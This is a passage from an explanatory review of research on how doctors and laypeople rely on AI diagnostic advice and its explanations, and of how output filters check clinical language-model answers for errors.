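The physicians clearly held back from following right advice. The AI was right for about four photographs in five, but with its help they put the correct disease first only about a third of the time. They included it among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, so many of them probably listed the AI's suggestion second or third. That may be sensible, since a doctor can order a test for the second diagnosis on a list. The written explanations also brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This is useful because a doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can ask a dermatologist.

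The physicians' caution also depended on when they saw the AI's answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, published by Xu's own department, Columbia DBMI, quotes him saying that doctors deferred particularly strongly when they saw a written explanation before forming their own view. When the explanation came first, the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points.

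### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

A trial with radiologists seems to contradict the finding that written reasons help doctors least. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed in their diagnoses after being randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a short standard answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

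Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. If that explained the gain, the radiologists who saw the reasoning should have rejected wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw the short answer. The table shows how often each group gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4.

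| GPT-4's output | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning did much better than the list of five, which led radiologists to accept most of the wrong diagnoses. Its advantage over the short answer came only from right diagnoses, mostly those that GPT-4 had supported with an incorrect explanation. If radiologists had been checking the steps, they should have been warier in those cases, but they followed the AI in 94.0% of them, slightly more often than when the reasoning was correct.

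Part of the 7.2 points also came from GPT-4 being right more often. It got 80% of the cases right when asked to reason step by step and 75% when asked for a short answer, a difference of one case in 20. When GPT-4 was right, roughly nine in ten radiologists agreed with it. When it was wrong, about three in ten repeated its mistake, so at most about seven in ten reached the correct diagnosis. The true share may be much lower, because radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis did not necessarily find the right one. The extra correct case therefore accounts for somewhere between 1 and 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

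Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Step-by-step reasoning still outperformed the short answer after they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But the difference was no longer significant among cases in which all three outputs were correct or all three were incorrect. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with the short answer and 95.8% with the list. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference. The advantage over the short answer was also not significant at the usual threshold when they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills.

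The short answers averaged 63 words and the step-by-step answers 189. Some of the short answers also mentioned the findings behind the conclusion. The trial therefore compared a long explanation with a brief one or none, whereas the group with the least help in the dermatology study saw only a label and a confidence score.

Even so, the radiologists' results look better than the laypeople's, because the radiologists followed more right advice without following more wrong advice. But there is little evidence about wrong advice, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the step-by-step cases and five of the short-answer cases, and these were not all the same patients. If one of the four was an obvious mistake, the 30.4% figure would reflect that case more than the effect of the reasoning.

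### When doctors ignore good advice

GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists in that trial, so each group would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers. In several other studies, doctors lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by following wrong advice.

In the most careful of these studies, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 participants from ten countries to check 50 head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull in three separate sessions. Participants had no AI in one session, an AI prediction in another, and a prediction with annotations on the scan in the third. Underreliance did more damage than overreliance and was associated with high uncertainty. The annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that did show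 a bleed.

*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial. Yesil (2026) summarises that version in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*. He reports that the AI was right in 80% of cases and that correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a right diagnosis by 84%. The 84% figure compares annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the prediction as well as any benefit of the annotations. It also leaves out the cases in which the AI was wrong.

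The annotations probably helped because doctors could check them, just as they could check a BNP value in the patient's record. A mark on a CT scan shows a trained reader where to look for blood.

The finding that underreliance does more harm depends partly on the mix of cases. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a reader of 50 scans gets 40 chances to reject right advice and ten to accept wrong advice. A reader who rejects one in ten of the right predictions loses four correct diagnoses, and would have to accept four of the ten wrong predictions to lose as many through overreliance. The result is a good guide to how doctors would fare with that AI, but it doesn't show that they are more inclined to doubt an AI than to trust it.

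Clinicians nonetheless often ignore the AI. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations of six kinds of diagnosis, including knee scans, heart tracings and endoscopy, with more than 300 medical professionals who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The advice improved their accuracy by two points on average, but the rate of appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%. Disregarding the AI was both more common and more damaging than misplaced trust in it.

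*First, do NOHARM*, the benchmark paper that also counts harm from omitted advice, includes a randomised trial of doctors using a more recent model, GPT-5.4. In April 2026, 101 American physicians in general practice, internal medicine and similar fields each wrote management plans for six cases that had originally gone to specialists. They wrote two plans with ordinary references, two with access to the model through a chat window, and two with any tool they liked. The researchers scored the plans against lists of appropriate and harmful actions that specialists had rated, and gave more weight to more serious errors.

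The physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they left out many of GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations. If they had added all its suggestions, good and bad, to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's answers in the same conversations. They evidently knew things the AI had missed, and would have lost little by being less selective about its advice.

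Some of the missing recommendations may not have been real omissions. The grading software was strict and often counted an action as missing if the physician had implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without writing them down.

The trial did not compare answers with and without explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations would have made the physicians more receptive. They could ask GPT-5.4 for its reasons, but in the 222 cases where they used the chat window, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages. Those who sent more did not write better plans.

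### How often do reviews find a benefit?

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Thirteen of the studies measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse.

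Even the five improvements are hard to interpret. Three studies in the review found that explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong, and two of them also found an overall improvement. The laypeople showed the same pattern with skin photographs, and the other three improvements could have the same cause. Only 13 of the 45 studies reported results separately for right and wrong advice, and only two measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice.

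Ud Din and colleagues give a more favourable count. Of the 34 imaging studies that explicitly measured clinicians' decisions, 23 (68%) reported a benefit, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. But the reviewers included studies that compared explained AI with no AI, as well as studies that compared it with unexplained AI. They list the trial with neurosurgeons as a positive example because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, although only 0.8 points of that rise came after the heat map appeared. The studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight of the 51 studies in the review as having a low risk of bias.

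Only six of the studies explicitly set out to test safety, for example by deliberately including cases that the AI got wrong. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two that found harm, clinicians followed the AI's advice in 86% of the cases it had misclassified. Both studies that found a benefit tested explanations designed to make clinicians stop and think.

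Clinicians' opinions of explanations were much more favorable. In the same review, 24 of 33 studies found that explanations increased trust or confidence, and 20 of 22 found that clinicians considered them useful in practice. A hospital that chose a system by asking its staff would probably choose one with explanations, whether or not the explanations helped staff catch mistakes.

### Why do the trials disagree?

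Expertise explains some of the disagreement. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice. One study that compared types of explanation found that they helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain of its answer. In the same study, explanations specific to the patient improved performance more than general information about how the model worked. But this was one of the two studies that found both an overall benefit and more harm from wrong advice, so the type of explanation that improved performance most was not necessarily the safest.

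Less experienced users have more to gain from good advice, but studies don't consistently find that AI helps them more. An earlier chest X-ray experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, suggested that AI advice would be particularly useful to emergency and internal medicine doctors, who read X-rays without being specialists in them. In Jackson and colleagues' review, however, nine studies found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more.

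Xu and colleagues found that laypeople who deferred to the AI had been less accurate to begin with (65.8%, against 72.5% for the others), and they suggest that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but the result follows partly from their definition of deference. They counted participants as deferential if they misjudged both of the photographs shown with wrong advice, and people who are bad at telling moles from melanoma will often do that even if they ignore the advice.

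The difficulty of the task also matters, because an explanation can't show much effect if nearly everyone is wrong or nearly everyone is right. The primary care physicians were close to the first case. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the second. It showed 22 general practitioners an AI's reasons for 40 diagnoses of lung disease, presented as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text, and varied how often the AI was wrong. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 97.5% with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one. The doctors had 90 seconds with each patient's records before seeing the AI's answer and then chose from three options, so they may hardly have needed the AI. The experiment also had no condition without an explanation.

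The AI's accuracy matters at least as much. The advice was right 83% of the time for laypeople, 75% or 80% for radiologists who saw a single diagnosis, and 80% for readers of head scans. At these rates, an explanation that simply persuades users to follow the advice, whether right or wrong, will tend to raise their scores, but with the biased Michigan model it could lower them. Trials of the same explanation can therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether the AI is accurate or biased, even if the explanation affects users' behaviour in the same way.

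Researchers also measure different things. In the experiment on lung disease, doctors trusted highlighted text most and preferred it to the other formats, but it did not make them more accurate. Some tasks have no simple right or wrong answer. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. A model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. A prediction that is off by ten days may still be better than the sonographer's own estimate, so the researchers had to devise a new measure of appropriate reliance.

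Almost all of these trials used written cases or stored images, and only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. On a ward, a doctor eventually learns whether the patient recovered, and might come to distrust a bad model that way. *Doctors Continued to Trust Mistaken AI Prompts Despite Recovery Data* (Khusainov, 2026), an article on a Russian medical news site, describes two online experiments in which Aranzazu Viñas, Fernando Blanco and Helena Matute tested this with 223 doctors. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI assigned each fictional patient to a group that was more or less likely to respond. The doctors decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

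The outcomes showed that the AI's classification was wrong, but doctors often kept following it. In one of the experiments, they did not notice that the drug had no effect. Feedback is even weaker with real patients, because the doctor who made the decision may not learn whether they recovered until weeks later, if ever.

The age of the models is another reason for caution. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V and Spitzer and colleagues used GPT-4, and much stronger models have since replaced both. The trial with the newer GPT-5.4 did not vary the explanations. A better model will make fewer mistakes, so doctors who follow it more will usually benefit more. But its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, particularly if its explanations for them are convincing.

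More accurate models also make the question harder to study. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a session of 20 cases will contain one wrong answer on average. Researchers must then use many more doctors and cases, or plant extra errors as the Michigan researchers did. Planting errors shows more clearly how doctors respond to wrong advice, but doctors who notice several mistakes in an afternoon may become more suspicious than they would be on a ward, where serious errors could be months apart.

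## Why do explanations persuade, and what helps users judge better?

In the clinical trials, explanations often changed little, or made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong. Researchers have offered three accounts of why. Users may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. They may decide that checking the AI's answer isn't worth the effort. Or the explanation may give them no way to check it. Most of the relevant experiments gave laypeople or students tasks such as puzzles, which let researchers control exactly when the AI is wrong.

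### A sign of competence

Designers of explanations usually assume that users will read each one and judge its content. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, doubt this, because careful reading takes effort, which people avoid where they can. They argue that users instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, and that giving reasons improves this impression. Explanations can then increase reliance even if nobody has examined them.

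Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 master's students RAVEN matrices, visual puzzles in which the solver works out which shape completes a pattern. The students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing a written explanation or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. DHInsights reports that laypeople in the dermatology study also often became more confident after an explanation, whether or not the AI was right. However, the students' confidence rose only slightly, and being more confident in an answer isn't the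 same as relying more on the AI.

People also seem to judge explanations partly by how they look. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. The best predictors of a correct AI answer included how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent the reasoning was. But the players' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations or used similar words to the question.

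### Is checking worth the effort?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, so users will check it only if they expect the gain to justify the effort of checking. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and each correct answer earns the user 50 cents. A perfect check changes the result one time in five, so it is worth 10 cents on average. If a correct answer earns only one cent, the check is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would put much effort into it.

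Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. As an explanation, some participants saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and the path went through a wall when the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In the largest mazes, which were much harder to solve unaided, it reduced overreliance. Raising the reward from one cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced overreliance. In a small follow-up, the software coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers.

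Some participants got the path in words instead ("left, up, right"), which was tedious to follow. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who had no explanation. This counts against the idea that explanations persuade just by being there, since the written directions should then have made people accept more wrong answers. But the researchers had tried to keep trust low by calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and letting participants see it make mistakes during practice.

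If people do weigh the effort of checking against its benefit in this way, they will have less reason to check a more accurate AI. At 95% accuracy, the perfect check in the example is worth only 2.5 cents. A doctor has far more at stake than 50 cents, but checking is also harder on a busy ward, and the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed error.

### Can the user check the answer at all?

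Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. They use the example of a maze, where finding a way out can mean exploring dozens of dead ends, but checking a drawn path takes moments. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, and the user doesn't need to trust the AI or know how it found the path. If the path crosses a wall, the user knows that this path fails, but not whether another one reaches the exit.

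A heat map on an X-ray doesn't show a doctor whether the AI's diagnosis is right. Colour over the ribs can discredit the AI's reasoning, but the patient may still have pneumonia. Even when the colour is over the lungs, the doctor has to decide whether they are infected, which was her original question. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) also argue in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* that heat maps and Shapley values don't let doctors verify a prediction.

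Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies to see whether people with an explained AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. They did in all five comparisons where the explanation let users verify the answer. They did in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence also outperformed both. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld devised their theory to explain these same results and decided for themselves which explanations counted as verifiable. Outperforming both the human and the AI is also a demanding standard, and an explanation could be useful without meeting it.

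Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. That is true of a maze, where a path is valid however the software found it, but less true of the 82-year-old's wrong score, which a doctor could catch only with a faithful map. They accept that an explanation can expose a glaring error like this one, but expect such cases to be rare because an AI can reach a wrong answer for a credible reason.

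### Puzzles, law school questions and used cars

Cohen and colleagues followed their small experiment with two larger ones. In the first, 100 students solved ten RAVEN puzzles each, with or without an AI that was right about six of them. In the second, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. The table shows how often students chose the AI's answer when the AI was right, and how often they found the correct answer when the AI was wrong.

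| | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Visual puzzles** | | |
| AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Stated probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| **LSAT questions** | | |
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The figures for visual puzzles suggest that fluent explanations stop people noticing mistakes. An early version of the paper, titled "The Persuasion Paradox", made roughly this claim, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The revised paper, however, reports that the differences in correction rates across the conditions were not statistically significant (*p* = .055). With 20 students per group and four wrong answers each, the percentages amount to 13 corrections out of 80 and 30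 out of 80. The two groups also worked with different AI models, so they may have faced different mistakes. The probability display covered every option, so it may have pointed students towards the right answer as well as warning them about the wrong one.

On the LSAT questions, the AI's written explanations worked best. Students who read them were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone, but no students answered the questions unaided, so it is unclear how much they contributed. A plausible reason for the reversal is that these explanations were easier to check. A student who reads that an argument confuses correlation with cause can reread the argument to see whether it does. It is harder to check a verbal description of a visual pattern against the picture.

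But the experts' explanations were also verbal, and they helped much less. They came from an earlier study of logical reasoning, and Fok and Weld had classed that study's explanations as not enabling verification. Evidently, an explanation isn't useful just because it is in the same medium as the problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that the task, the AI model and the explanations all changed between their two experiments, so they can't tell from the results which of these mattered.

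*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment with more participants and a clearer result. The 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made them follow correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Appropriate reliance rose by about three points because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice. The most accurate group was right 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by following all the advice.

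Some participants also saw separate verdicts that the AI had reached from the photographs and from the technical details. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether these verdicts agreed or not. Participants still followed the advice more when they could see that the verdicts agreed, and seeing a disagreement made no difference. Overall, showing the separate verdicts reduced how often people overrode wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants had treated agreement as a sign of competence, as Buçinca and colleagues would predict. The assumption was understandable, since agreement is often informative. In the trivia tournament, teams that changed their answer because the AIs agreed were always right.

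### Deciding before seeing the AI

If users don't think about explanations, designers can try cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision and prompts the user to think. Buçinca and colleagues tested three forms of it with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested substitutes. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

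When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately accepted it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the cognitive forcing groups. The forcing groups also found the right ingredient more often in these cases, 27% of the time compared with 8%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). These averages imply that people followed right suggestions about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without, and that the gap between *a* and *b*, the rates at which users follow right and wrong advice, widened from about 8 points to 19. Forcing made participants better at telling good suggestions from bad, but they also rejected more of the good ones, which were three times as common as the bad. Forcing would be most worthwhile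 where the AI is often wrong, or where accepting a bad suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

Forcing designs also take more time, and participants found them more complex. Average ratings of preference and trust were slightly lower with forcing, but the differences were not significant. The people who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, they became better at the whole task, including choosing a substitute, while others improved reliably only at spotting the ingredient.

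The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a pause. There is still some reason to prefer deciding first in medicine, because doctors in the dermatology study deferred more to the AI when they saw a written explanation before forming their own view.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score takes almost no effort to read. Students working on the visual puzzles rated stated probabilities as clearer than explanations. But a score helps users catch a mistake only if it is low when the AI is wrong. On the LSAT questions, the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Students who saw the probabilities were right 47.0% of the time, no better than those who saw only the answer (48.5%). In the meal experiment, a message giving the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference.

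Comparing confidence scores from different systems is even harder. Trivia teams saw suggestions from two AI agents, each with a confidence score. When the players relied on those scores to choose an answer, they were right 52.3% of the time. The agents had different builders, and a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

When a well-calibrated AI reports 95% confidence, it will still be wrong about 5% of the time. By the usual definition, a user who accepts one of those wrong answers is overreliant. Fok and Weld disagree with this standard and would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI is more likely than the user to be right, given what the user could know at the time. On that view, a calibrated score works if a doctor can use it to recognize when her own judgment is more likely to be right, even though she will still follow some wrong advice.

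Calibrated scores may not be best for teaching people to judge unaided. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people learned to identify images of blasts, immature blood cells that can indicate leukaemia. Some practised with probabilities from a miscalibrated, overly conservative AI and others with probabilities from a recalibrated version. The miscalibrated AI improved people's own calibration, which suggests that developers should test displays for training separately from displays for use on a ward.

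### The AI's record on similar cases

Users can't tell which answers to doubt from an AI's overall accuracy, because that figure is the same for every case. Knowing how accurate the AI has been on similar cases might help. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Predictions* with 272 people, who judged whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. One group had no AI. The others saw the answers of an AI that was 80% accurate, either alone or with one of three figures: its overall accuracy, its confidence in each answer, or its accuracy for similar people. To produce the last figure, the researchers trained a second model on the AI's mistakes and used it to sort people into groups for which the AI had done well or badly.

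Confidence scores and records both helped participants judge when to follow the AI, and records seemed to help slightly more. Behzad and colleagues reported that any information about performance improved decisions. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) shares several authors with their paper and appears to describe the same experiment, but it concludes that stating the overall accuracy did not improve decisions.

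They add that the AI's record on similar people was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. This is puzzling, because the researchers had picked cases in which the confidence score and the record were both above 80% or both below it. The record therefore looked good in those cases too. Perhaps it was less extreme than the confidence score, or people took it less literally.

Participants needed little effort to use the record, and they made better decisions without reporting that they understood the AI any better. Most of the work falls to the developer, who needs many past cases with known outcomes and a sensible way to group them. For the 82-year-old, a record for patients over 80 would have shown how unreliable the pneumonia score was, while a record for all patients with low oxygen might have hidden it. The second model in the income experiment predicted the AI's mistakes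 with only 66% accuracy.

Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, while doctors often don't find out. Such feedback can help a lot. In the trivia tournament, players saw the results after each question, and when their two AIs disagreed, they went from picking the right one 27.1% of the time to 75.0% over the rounds.

### Evidence for and against each option

Most explainable AI follows an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed an alternative, Evaluative AI, in which the system makes no recommendation. For a breathless patient, it might list the findings for and against pneumonia, then do the same for heart failure. With no answer to accept, the doctor would have to weigh the evidence herself, which Miller expected to take more effort.

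The results so far conflict. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked participants to estimate how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. Those who could click to see evidence for and against did no better than the others, and they engaged little with the evidence. Kornowicz also describes an experiment by Le and colleagues on judging house prices, in which evidence without a recommendation improved decisions and took no extra time. Le's participants had 6 facts to consider, compared with 20 in Kornowicz's study, and they saw some of the evidence without asking for it.

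The kind of evidence may matter as much as the format. Kornowicz gave participants Shapley values as evidence, but they could not check whether a factor such as a person's age deserved the weight the model gave it. If Fok and Weld are right, removing the recommendation would do little to fix that.

### Explanations that cite checkable evidence

A more direct application of their theory is an explanation that points to something the user can look up. In the trivia tournament, players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. One team correctly switched from an answer with 95% confidence to one with 80% because the second explanation cited the question's text. But Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random. AI agents may have cited clues more often on questions that were easy for them, in which case switching to their answers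 would have helped anyway. The players were also unusually skilled and keen, and discussed each answer with teammates.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to review an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims and decide whether to use each verdict or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on with one click. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict, or of the AI's uncertainty about it.

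Participants used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They generally preferred the documents to the AI's explanations, but this doesn't prove that the documents improved their judgment, because every group had them. Participants sometimes took statistics in a document as a sign of credibility, since the researchers had removed the sources' names.

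When an explanation summarized the documents, only 55% to 57% of people opened all of them, compared with 83% when there was no explanation. This did not measurably increase overreliance in the experiment, where each claim came with two short documents and a five-minute limit. But a hospital record can run to hundreds of pages, and a doctor who reads only the AI's summary will miss whatever the AI left out.

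## How do output filters work, and how accurate are they?

The main argument for leaving some of the checking to an output filter is that software can read a whole hospital record for every answer, even when the ward is busy. The filter's value depends on which errors it can detect and how often it raises a false alarm.

### One drafted answer

Suppose a doctor asks a language model how to treat the breathless 82-year-old, who has heart failure. The model drafts a reply saying that he probably has pneumonia because his white cell count is raised, that his kidney function is normal, and that he should take 500 mg of the antibiotic clarithromycin twice a day. His record shows that he weighs 70 kg, has a creatinine level (a blood marker of kidney function) of 2.0 mg/dL, and takes simvastatin daily for cholesterol.

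The filter begins by splitting the draft into claims that it can test separately. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that searches clinical notes for signs of bowel cancer and turns its findings into seven standard records, each with a prediction and the evidence for it. The component that writes the records has no access to the note, so it cannot add evidence or change a finding. Language models do such narrow jobs well. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), AI raters picked out diagnoses and recommendations from longer texts. A clinician checked their work and found that at least 95% of the items they picked out were correct, and that they had found at least 96% of the items they should have.

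The filter then tests each claim.

| Claim in the draft | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| His white cell count is raised | Compare with laboratory results | Supported |
| His kidney function is normal | Recalculate from the record | Contradicted |
| He should take 500 mg twice a day | Look up the dose limit | Too much for his kidneys |
| He can take clarithromycin (implied) | Look up drug interactions | Unsafe with simvastatin |
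| He probably has pneumonia | Ask a second language model | Plausible |

The kidney test uses a standard formula for men: (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine). This gives 58 × 70 ÷ 144, or about 28 millilitres a minute. Doctors usually halve the dose of clarithromycin when the result is below 30.

Next, the filter combines the results into a verdict. *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) uses two AI raters, one for clinical risk and one for invented or illogical content. Each gives a score from 1 to 5, and the system releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it sends the objections back to the model, allows up to three rewrites, and blocks the answer if it still fails. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) describes a filter that also escalates an answer to a clinician if two attempts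 at repair fail.

In the example, the model might respond to the objections by replacing clarithromycin with doxycycline, an antibiotic that suits the man's kidneys and does not interact with simvastatin. The new draft would pass every test in the table, but he would still be treated for a disease he does not have. The tests would also not catch his missing diuretic, because the draft contains no claim about it.

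### What can each kind of test recognise?

Fixed rules suit errors that someone can define in advance, such as an excessive dose or a forbidden combination of drugs. The same input always produces the same result, and a pharmacist can read the rule. The filter built by Wu and colleagues has 15 rules and requires the model to attach a form to each answer, listing the type of advice, the model's confidence and any missing information. One rule immediately blocks the answer if the model looked up the wrong patient. Another flags a specific drug dose in an answer labelled as general education. Some rules work only if the model fills in the form correctly. For example, a rule against recommending treatment while information is missing will not help if the form wrongly indicates that nothing is missing.

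Rules work poorly for checking meaning. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system that rejects any AI-written text containing a number it cannot trace to the input. This blocks an invented potassium level, but not text that describes a dangerously high level as normal.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so nobody has to write every rule. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a classifier trained partly on pairs of answers that differed in only one risky detail, which should discourage it from relying on irrelevant features such as length. One example is an answer that gave a patient's level of one enzyme as 204.5, when the correct figure was 39 and 204.5 was the level of a different enzyme. Another answer recommended a statin to a patient with an LDL cholesterol of 195 and cited an American guideline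 that excludes patients above 190. The statin might still have been appropriate, but the guideline did not support it. The classifier also labels an answer unsafe if missing or conflicting information leaves a serious concern unresolved, so some flags mean only that the answer's safety was unconfirmed. A classifier will probably do worst on dangers unlike those in its training examples.

A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge if a developer gives it written criteria. This is the most flexible test, since the criteria can cover anything from tone to missed emergencies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies, most of which used AI judges to grade medical AI systems. It warns that judges may give higher scores to longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and the output of related models. A judge may also have learned the same wrong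 fact as the model it is checking. Supplying the judge with reliable sources should help, but only six of the studies did so.

With retrieval, software looks up guidelines, drug references or the patient's record and compares each claim with what it finds. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) classifies health claims as supported, contradicted or unaddressed. Developers need to decide how to handle unaddressed claims, since blocking them all will withhold many true statements and passing them all will let through errors the sources do not mention. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests a design in which the model attaches a word-for-word quotation from a guideline to each clinical claim. Software can easily check whether the quotation is genuine, but a genuine quotation may not apply to the patient, as the statin example shows. For this reason, *VERGE* adds an AI judge. If the model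 reports that a symptom is absent, *VERGE* also searches the note for evidence that it is present.

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion* cites another system in which requiring web searches cut the rate of hallucinations (plausible but false statements) from about 10% to 3% but made responses three to five times slower.

Software can also ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. *Calibrated?* (2026) grouped repeated answers by clinical meaning, so that different wordings of the same diagnosis counted as one. A common measure of disagreement is entropy, −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, while a split of six, three and one gives about 1.3. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing, but answers with low entropy can still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake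 every time. For example, the biased Michigan model would give the 82-year-old the same pneumonia score every time it ran.

### Why can most flags be false?

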